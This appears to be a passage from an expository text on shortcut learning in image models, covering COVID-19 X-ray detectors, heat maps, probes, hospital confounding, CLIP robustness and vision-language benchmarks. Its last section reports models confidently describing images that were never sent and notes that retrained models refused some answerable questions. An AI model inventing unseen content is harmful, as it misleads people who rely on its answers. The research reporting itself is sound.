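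### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the film

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks used in the X-rays. Their first dataset had 408 positive X-rays, taken from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so each label had its own source, as with the detectors of generated images. The second dataset seemed safer because both positive and negative X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain.

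DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. They reported AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out X-rays, but only 0.76 and 0.70 when they tested the networks on the dataset not used for training. The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

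Performance fell as much in simpler models. The researchers also considered whether the gap arose because X-rays printed in articles show clearer signs of disease than those of patients who merely tested positive. But it remained when they counted an X-ray from Valencia as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To draw heat maps, they compared each X-ray *x* with many reference X-rays *x′*, which were negative images from the training set. The credit for pixel *i* is

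φᵢ = average of (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

where ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* is how strongly the score responds to that pixel, and the average covers many references and many steps in a gradual change from *x′* to *x*. A pixel that is the same in the X-ray and in every reference gets no credit, however strongly the network responds to it. The choice of references can therefore affect the map, although DeGrave and colleagues got similar maps with references from the other dataset.

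The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. These letters had a different style in the positive and negative X-rays.

The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% in the negative X-ray. It fell only from above 99.99% to about 98.7% in the positive one, where other cues were enough to keep the answer "positive". Both changes were much larger than the researchers would expect from swapping random patches of the same size. These figures come from a single pair of X-rays, so they are weak evidence of the average effect.

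DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, because half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset and shortcuts could explain part of the rest. For example, networks can identify a patient's sex in X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital, which would help wherever more men than women have the disease. This is a good reason not to treat a high score on another dataset as proof that a network is detecting signs of the disease, but the researchers did not measure how much of the remaining performance such shortcuts explain.

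### Cues without a location

A heat map shows where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If it highlights a lung, the network may have used signs of disease or just the sharpness of the image there. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast could in fact both serve as shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset of COVID-19 X-rays. For *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), clinicians reviewed 500 heat maps from detectors tested on the same dataset. The maps often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy areas in the lungs that are typical of the disease. This was good reason to distrust the detectors, but the maps could not have shown a reader that sharpness was a possible cue.

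Removing the suspicious regions doesn't solve this problem either. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues cropped their X-rays to the lungs, which removed most of the letters and arrows. One network still had an AUC of 1.00 on new X-rays from the sources it had trained on, but 0.38, worse than guessing, on X-rays from other sources. A network trained on X-rays from one regional health system did better on other sources, but its AUC still fell from 0.96 to 0.63. After training a network further on X-rays from new sources, the researchers used heat maps to check whether it now relied on the lungs, and found the results inconclusive.

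### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

In the horse example, the tag was easy to spot once the map highlighted it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how well such methods work when nobody knows what to look for. The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data for three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always accompanied one label.

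They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the answer to that label more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then showed both kinds of network images containing the tag. For each heat map, they measured its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0:

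| Heat-map method | Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dog pictures, the plain gradient even gave a slightly higher score for the network that did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a good reason to test whether the network relies on it, but doesn't prove that it does. None of the methods reliably showed that the network relied on the blurred background.

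They also compared the two networks' maps on images without the tag, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. The maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, mostly in the range the paper calls weak. But an engineer with one network has no reliable network to compare it with.

The more useful evidence comes from their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each person rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about shortcuts, people gave a network that relied on one a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with a heat map. The median for a sound network was 4, so the heat map made people more cautious about the faulty network, but not enough to reject it.

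Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. A person gives TCAV examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method finds the direction in the representation that corresponds to that concept. It then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score for a label. It works only for concepts that somebody has thought to test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and its subtitle suggests that some of these methods may be effective.

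### What probes found in MedCLIP

Probes avoid the problem of location because they can use information spread over the whole image. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used them to study MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. They kept the settings of its image network fixed and attached 17 probes at different depths, training each to predict a disease from the representation at its depth.

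One of the diseases was a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A model that relies on recognising the drain will find patients who are already being treated and may miss those who are not. Earlier researchers had found this problem in a network trained on the same American X-rays. Its AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The difference was much smaller for the last MedCLIP probe, which had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

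Pedersen and colleagues saw signs of shortcuts in the probes' confidence, which is the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. Confidence rose late in the network, both for images with drains and for images without them. In earlier experiments by others, an artificial square in the image had caused a late rise and artificial noise an early one, so Pedersen and colleagues took the late rise as consistent with reliance on the drain. This is weak evidence, because a collapsed lung also appears in a particular place in the image and could cause a late rise too. Also, three of the five images that the researchers examined were wrongly labeled "no drain".

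The paper's results by scanner, from a Spanish dataset, are more revealing than its discussion suggests. Philips scanners produced about half of the test images but 78 of the 82 that showed a collapsed lung. The last probe's AUC was 0.801 on Philips images, 0.852 on images from the other make of scanner, and 0.875 on all images. The combined AUC can exceed both of the others only if the probe ranks pairs of images more accurately when they come from different makes of scanner. These figures imply that it ranked a Philips image of a collapsed lung above a healthy image from the other make at least 94% of the time, compared with 80% when both images came from Philips scanners. The probe was probably using the make of scanner or something correlated with it, though 82 cases are too few for precise figures.

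### Why readable information may go unused

MedCLIP may not use the shortcut that the probe learned. The probe learned from a dataset in which the scanner predicted the disease, whereas MedCLIP had trained on other datasets. For the probe to learn the shortcut, MedCLIP's image network only had to encode enough information about the scanner. MedCLIP normally diagnoses disease by comparing an image with text, and previous work found that the resulting probabilities cluster around 0.5. The probes were overconfident, so their behaviour is a poor guide to MedCLIP's own answers.

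A two-number representation shows how a network can encode something without using it. Let *g* describe the ground and *a* the animal, and let the network's last step calculate

*s* = *g* + 0 × *a*

A probe can identify the animal perfectly from *a*, but changing *a* never changes the score *s*. To find out whether a network uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's answer changes. Stojnić and colleagues used probes to find traces of cameras and compression in a network, then did this by measuring how much those traces interfered with its recognition of the object.

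A probe that fails is also hard to interpret. A linear probe can't detect whether two numbers have the same sign, although a later layer of the network could. A more complex probe can, but it may be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the representation.

Information a network doesn't use can become a shortcut when the training data make it useful. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks that identified a patient's sex from one X-ray with an AUC of 0.96, and age with an AUC above 0.90. When they trained networks to diagnose a disease on data in which an attribute like sex or age matched the diagnosis perfectly, the networks often learned to predict the attribute instead of the disease.

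### Adding one disease to an X-ray

A diagnostic network may also use one disease as a cue for another. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. The researchers added diseases to X-rays without any findings and gave the edited images to four existing models. All four also raised their predictions for diseases that the researchers had not added. In Ark+, a large model that was the least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

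Some of those predictions may have been right, because the editor also made changes that the researchers hadn't requested. For most of the other diseases they requested, radiologists found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images. The figure was 92% for fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies heart disease. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in these images was not necessarily using a shortcut. The results are more convincing for diseases that the editor rarely added by accident.

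Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. It relied much less on these shortcuts, but it tended to miss a disease when another was present, because each edit had added only one disease and the model had learned that pattern.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Altering the network instead of the image can show whether it encodes an object that it fails to name. Much of this work uses *Waterbirds*, Sagawa and colleagues' dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The two types of bird and two backgrounds form four groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among them.

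Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of the worst group:

minimise max_g *L_g*

where *L_g* is the average loss in group *g*. At each step, their method gives more weight to groups with a high loss, so a small group can have a large influence for as long as the network gets it wrong.

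By itself, this has a limited effect on a large network, which can memorise the 56 exceptions. Every group then has almost no training loss, so the method has nothing left to correct. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to about 77%, and to about 85% when the researchers also penalised large weights strongly enough to prevent memorising. The same penalty made ordinary training much worse, because the network no longer fit the exceptions.

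This method changes the whole network, so it can't show whether the ordinary network had already encoded what it needed to identify the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested that in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last step, and trained a new last step on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to about 93%, at least as high as with group-robust training. The unchanged representation must therefore already have contained enough information to identify the birds on either background.

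The two-number representation shows how this can happen. Let *g* be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and *a* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. If the original last step calculates 3*g* + *a*, a waterbird on land gets −3 + 1 = −2, and the network labels it a landbird. A new last step trained on balanced data, where the background doesn't predict the label, learns to rely on *a* and labels the same bird correctly. The original network would also recognise the bird with the background removed, since *g* would be zero. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their network recognised birds well without backgrounds.

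A model can therefore contain information about an object that has little effect on its decision. If it fails on a cow at the beach, the background outweighed the cow, but the model may still have learned something about cows. That unused information doesn't help anyone who relies on the original model's answers. The new last step is also a kind of probe. It shows that the information is available in a simple form, but not that the original network used it or that it forms a coherent idea of a bird.

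One could also reasonably object that the network did not find the better rule by itself. The researchers supplied extra images in which bird and background were unrelated, and they needed to know each image's group to select them. The original training images strongly favoured the background, and the bird became the better cue only because of the balanced set.

The other objection is more serious when asking whether a model can learn from one collection. Before the networks were given any Waterbirds images, they had trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs of dozens of bird species. Some or most of what they encoded about birds may have come from ImageNet.

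Jabbour and colleagues reversed the arrangement to show how much such earlier training can matter. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia on data without the skew, then froze it and trained only a new last step to detect heart failure, using data skewed towards older patients. On data without that skew, the resulting network's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a network trained entirely on the skewed data. The last step learned only from skewed data, but it used a representation from a task in which age was not a shortcut. The study was small, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

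If a network had no earlier training and an easy cue predicts every label in its data, it may have no knowledge of the object to recover. Shah and colleagues analysed networks that started from random settings and found that the weights on a harder cue barely changed when an easier one predicted every label. A new last layer can only use what the rest of the network has learned to encode.

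## What happens when more sources are added

Training on several sources can keep a network from relying on the scenery or scanner of a single collection, but it can also create a new shortcut. In the earlier calculation with two environments, adding the second helped because the ground predicted the label less reliably there. Hospitals, however, differ both in their equipment and in the proportion of their patients who are ill, so when a training set mixes two hospitals, recognising the hospital helps to predict the disease.

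### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The researchers thought part of this gap was real, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling may explain some of the rest, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

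They trained one network on the NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, and tested all three on X-rays kept out of training. The scores are AUCs, the chance of ranking a patient with pneumonia above one without it:

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
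| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from its two training sources and 0.815 in Indiana. This gap is not clear evidence of a failure to generalise, because the same network also scored far below 0.931 at Mount Sinai and the NIH separately. The combined score is higher because it also compares patients across the two hospitals. Given the disease rates, about three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and the network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The figures in the table imply that the pooled network correctly ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals.

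Recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank two patients from the same one. Indiana's 0.815 should therefore be compared with the within-hospital scores of 0.805 and 0.733, and by that comparison the pooled network did no worse in Indiana. It also did better there than either network trained on one source. This may be chance, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the pooled network's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The clearest failure was in the internal test, which made the network look much better at finding pneumonia than it was at any single hospital.

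### How a network recognises the hospital

A network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right was a strong clue, but the network could identify the source without it. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

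Using data from only one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only later, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

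### Changing only the disease rates

Zech and colleagues then tested whether unequal disease rates were what made the networks use the hospital. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from the same group | AUC in Indiana |
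|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal across the training hospitals, knowing a patient's hospital did not help predict the disease, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. As the rates diverged, its scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. In the two most unequal groups, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, slightly higher than the network trained with equal rates achieved from the X-rays. A network could therefore reduce its loss considerably by identifying the hospital, without learning anything about lungs.

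The rise in the internal scores is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because, with only 39 cases, the confidence intervals for the five networks overlap. Even so, this comparison is better evidence than the first, because the number of patients, the hospitals and the overall disease rate stayed the same.

### Single-hospital models that transferred well

Models trained at one hospital sometimes work well elsewhere. Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *CheXpedition*, took the ten best available models from a competition based on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and tested them on 420 X-rays from the NIH without further training. The average AUC over five findings was 0.897. At the same false-alarm rates as a group of radiologists, the models caught more cases of partly collapsed lung (75.0% against 64.6%), enlarged heart (61.7% against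 48.5%) and fluid around the lungs (80.6% against 76.1%). On the other two findings, they did about as well as the radiologists.

The models' average AUC also fell only from 0.924 to 0.916 when a doctor used a phone to photograph the Stanford X-rays on a computer screen, despite some glare and odd angles. None of the models had learned to detect tuberculosis, but they did score X-rays for consolidation, a clouding of the lung that the disease often causes. Those scores separated tuberculosis patients from healthy people with an average AUC of 0.851 on collections from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in the United States.

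A shortcut that worked only at Stanford would have failed in these tests, so the models must have used cues that also hold elsewhere. Those cues needn't be signs of disease; Zech and colleagues point out that chest drains accompany collapsed lungs wherever doctors treat them. Rajpurkar and colleagues claim that heat maps show their models using clinically relevant information rather than such accompanying cues. But they made the maps for a baseline model, mainly to sort mistakes about one finding, and heat maps show only where a cue is. The ten models were the best of 94 entries, and each combined the outputs of 8 to 32 networks, so their results show what is possible more than what is typical.

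A later comparison gave much worse results. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four collections (from Stanford, a Boston hospital, the NIH and a Spanish hospital) and tested every network on all four. The networks had average AUCs between 0.742 and 0.944 on the collections they were trained on. Those trained on Stanford X-rays and tested on NIH ones, as in *CheXpedition*, scored only 0.475 to 0.613, and some did no better than guessing.

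Several differences could explain this contrast. Rafferty and Rajan kept about 14,000 of more than 224,000 Stanford X-rays after filtering. They tested single networks, covered partly different findings, and scored the answers against labels that software had extracted from written reports. Two radiologists checked samples of the Stanford and Boston labels and often disagreed with them.

Differences between the hospitals can't explain all the variation either. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are two sizes of the same design, but when trained on Stanford X-rays, they scored 0.590 and 0.880 in Spain. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so the gap may be due as much to chance in training as to network size. Some transfers were more consistent. All seven networks trained on the Spanish X-rays scored between 0.806 and 0.830 at the NIH. The networks trained on Boston X-rays scored at most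 0.582 on Stanford X-rays, although the same software had labelled both collections.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Rafferty and Rajan trained each network on one collection. Compton, Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of adding a second in *When More is Less* (2023), using X-rays from the same four sources. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one network on X-rays from a single hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital and a second one, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. The four groups were the patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

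Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations (43%). This is surprising because the added X-rays came from a hospital that was part of the test, which made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, the share of combinations that got worse rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of a second source therefore came from having more images.

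Compton and colleagues blame the same shortcut as in the pneumonia study. Fluid in the lungs, for example, appears in 26.0% of the Stanford X-rays but only 1.2% of the Spanish ones. A network that treats signs of a Stanford X-ray as evidence of fluid will do better on Stanford patients who have it and Spanish patients who don't, and worse on the other two groups. In 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse, accuracy rose on the groups where the shortcut gives the right answer and fell on the others.

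Networks can detect which hospital an X-ray came from. A linear probe could identify the source almost perfectly from the representations of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals those networks had never seen. A network trained to tell four hospitals apart from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the X-ray was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Some of the harm may have another explanation. A classifier that gives the more probable answer will predict a rare disease less often if the added hospital has few cases, even if it ignores which hospital a patient came from. It then misses more sick patients, who are usually the group with the lowest accuracy. The median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, so the networks were already missing many sick patients. The harm was generally greater when the disease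 was rarer at the added hospital than at the first, which fits both explanations.

### Balancing the sources

The experiment with engineered disease rates suggests an easy fix: make the rates equal. Compton and colleagues did this by removing healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer. This improved 45 of the 47 combinations that a second hospital had made worse, and 33 of those 45 now did better than a network trained on one hospital. But removing healthy patients also makes the disease more common in the training data overall, so the improvement doesn't show whether equal rates or the higher overall rate helped.

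Balancing reduced worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 combinations where adding the second hospital had already helped, probably because balancing discards data. It also doesn't always remove the influence of the hospital. Suppose a faint shadow can come from disease or from a fault in one hospital's scanner. Even when both hospitals have the same disease rate, knowing which hospital an image came from helps to interpret the shadow, so a network can still learn to use that information. It would be useless or misleading at a third hospital.

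The effect of adding a hospital also depends on the disease. A second hospital almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart but rarely improved detection of pneumonia, although the rates of both conditions varied widely between hospitals. The researchers suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the hospital as a cue. That would fit the earlier experiments on availability, in which networks relied less on an accompanying cue when the object was easier to use, but the study doesn't rule out other reasons, such as differences in labelling.

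### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Collections of web images combine far more sources than any group of hospitals. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and its accuracy falls less than the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet when the test images change. On a second ImageNet test, gathered later by a similar procedure, most of those networks lose about 12 percentage points, while CLIP loses about 6.

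Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated why. A model that is more accurate on ImageNet usually does better on other tests too, so they used a measure called *effective robustness*, which allows for this:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β gives the accuracy on the changed test expected of an ordinary ImageNet network with the same acc₁. If networks that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the changed test, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the changed test has an effective robustness of 6 points.

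CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways that could explain its advantage. It was trained on more images and different ones, learned from captions, used a different loss function, and classifies images by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the explanation, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

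To test whether captions improve robustness, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on these images with their text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their labels. The captions gave no extra robustness on most tests. Starting from the text part of OpenAI's CLIP model made the new model more accurate, but again no more robust relative to its accuracy.

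They also tried the reverse, removing nearly all the language from a collection on which CLIP does show extra robustness. They trained a network to match altered copies of the same image, using about 15 million Flickr photographs from YFCC and no text. They then trained it further as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Different phrases and different losses didn't explain CLIP's robustness either.

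Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images. Captions help indirectly, because engineers can use them to assemble a varied collection without labelling every picture. The experiments are convincing about captions but less convincing about variety, because the researchers did not measure it or change it on its own. The experiments show that some collections produce more robust models than others, but they don't identify which property of the collections is responsible.

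### Drawings in the training data

One such property could be that web collections already contain the kinds of picture that the tests treat as new. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the closest matches to their test sketches, many other drawings remained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* counted such pictures by labelling 19,000 web images by hand and training classifiers to sort the rest into natural images, renditions such as drawings and paintings, and ambiguous cases. At least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million images were renditions, or about 16 million, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. After the earlier study's deletions, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of its training set, or about 12 million images.

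CLIP did considerably worse on renditions when it trained without any of these drawings, but some of the drop in accuracy could have come from losing other images. To be confident of excluding the drawings, the researchers kept only the 57 million images, about 28% of the collection, that their classifier labeled natural with high confidence. This also removed collages, pictures of text and probably many ordinary photographs. In several of the tests, at least 5% of the images were of the wrong kind, such as natural photographs among the renditions. The researchers removed these before testing because they would have raised the scores of a model trained on photographs.

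Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed the training images least similar to six standard tests, and a model trained on the remaining 100 million did about as well on those tests as one trained on all 200 million. The discarded images may still be useful for other tasks, but the result suggests that a wider collection helps mainly when it contains images somewhat like those the model will later be used on. However, the study of renditions found that training on one kind of image gave some ability on the other, so the benefit isn't limited to styles in the training data.

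### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Disease rates vary from hospital to hospital, but some misleading cues are much the same in every source. Most photographs of polar bears show snow or ice, whoever took them, so a model trained on photographs from thousands of websites could still learn to identify the bears by the snow.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether backgrounds influence CLIP's answers, using CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. *SwordBench* (2026) describes one part of the set as showing the animals in their usual surroundings and the other as showing them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models did reasonably well on the first part and significantly worse on the second, so the background influenced their answers despite their broad training. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) notes that these are natural images,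 unlike the pasted pictures in Waterbirds, so flaws from pasting can't explain the drop. But photographs of animals in unusual places may also differ in distance, pose or lighting, which the camera-trap studies could not fully separate from the scenery.

### Adding language to image training

Another way to widen training is to keep the images and add knowledge from a different medium. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of using a language model already trained on text.

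In the explicit method, the language model converts a short description of each category into a list of numbers. For each batch of images, the researchers compare two tables, *S_v* for how similar the images' representations are to one another and *S_l* for how similar the descriptions of their categories are. Training then minimises

*L* = *L*_cls + λ ‖*S_v* − *S_l*‖²/*N*²

where *L*_cls is the usual classification loss, *N* is the number of images in the batch, and λ sets how much the descriptions count. If the descriptions of a cow and a horse are similar, the network learns to represent cows and horses similarly. The implicit method uses no descriptions. It passes the image representation through layers of the language model, which stay fixed while the rest of the network trains.

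The explicit method improved ordinary recognition, raising accuracy on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 58.7% to 65.6%. It also raised the same network's accuracy on paintings and other renditions, but only from 10.6% to 15.0%. The implicit method did slightly better than the explicit one on most of the tests for shortcuts. One test used celebrity photographs in which hair colour was a misleading cue to gender. Accuracy on women who weren't blonde, who were mostly missing from the training images, rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with the explicit method and to 53.8% with the implicit one.

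The results on Waterbirds were weaker:

| Test images | No language | Explicit method | Implicit method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The paper presents the last row as a large relative gain, but the best network still misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land. The gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land didn't shrink; it was 64 points without language and 65 to 67 points with it. For landbirds, the gap narrowed by four to five points. Most of the improvement on waterbirds therefore looks like better recognition in general, or a greater tendency to answer "waterbird", rather than less reliance on the background. Last-layer retraining had done far better on the worst group, helped by balanced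 extra images and earlier training on ImageNet.

The researchers also checked how much of the benefit came from language. In the celebrity test, the explicit method raised overall accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%. Accuracy still reached 67.3% when they replaced the language model's learned settings with random ones, and 68.9% when they gave the categories the wrong descriptions. The implicit method raised accuracy to 75.9%, and to 70.9% when they shuffled the language model's settings. The intact versions scored three to five points higher than the altered ones, which supports Gowda and colleagues' conclusion that the meaning of the text contributes. But more than half of each improvement appeared without that meaning, so much of the benefit must come from other effects of the added loss or layers.

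## Whether models trained on web-scale data look at the object

Gowda and colleagues used a language model to help train an image network. In commercial vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, a language model generates the answers. Many such systems have an image encoder, a network like the image half of CLIP, which turns the picture into lists of numbers. A language model trained on vast amounts of web text then processes those numbers along with the question.

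Broad training data made CLIP less sensitive to changes in its test images. But training on text also lets these larger models answer without using the image, which an image classifier can't do. Their training text contains many statements that dogs have four legs, so a correct answer to "How many legs does this dog have?" doesn't show that the model counted. Researchers have tested whether models use the image by leaving it out and by showing images that contradict the expected answer.

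### Describing images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures, from chest X-rays to street scenes, and sent them without any pictures to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered confidently more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers call this the *mirage effect*. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate numbered BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

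The rate depends on the prompt. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. The rate was lower in the companies' own chat applications than in the interfaces that programmers use, but adding a line that mentioned an attachment raised it to similar levels.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reported similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models, on a test that also included blank and unrelated pictures. Training can largely remove the habit. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), it cut the rate across ten base models from 45–88% to 3–18%. The retrained models no longer described blank images, and their remaining errors involved wrong pictures of the right general kind. But they also declined to answer some questions paired with the correct image.

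A model that does not detect that an image is missing may still use an image when it has one. The mirage effect matters here mainly because it lets researchers measure how much of a benchmark a model can pass without the images.

### An X-ray test passed without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, first with the images or videos and then without them. They divided the second score by the first and called the result the *mirage score*. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

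Several of the prompts told the model to select exactly one answer, so it was not allowed to decline. Its score without images therefore shows how well it can guess from the text. Medical questions often describe the patient, and some diagnoses are much more common than others. The models may also have seen parts of the benchmarks in training. Naming the benchmark in the prompt made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate.

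GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were there. But the new prompt also required a written reason, so the comparison changed two things at once.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. The model has 3 billion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in some leading systems. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

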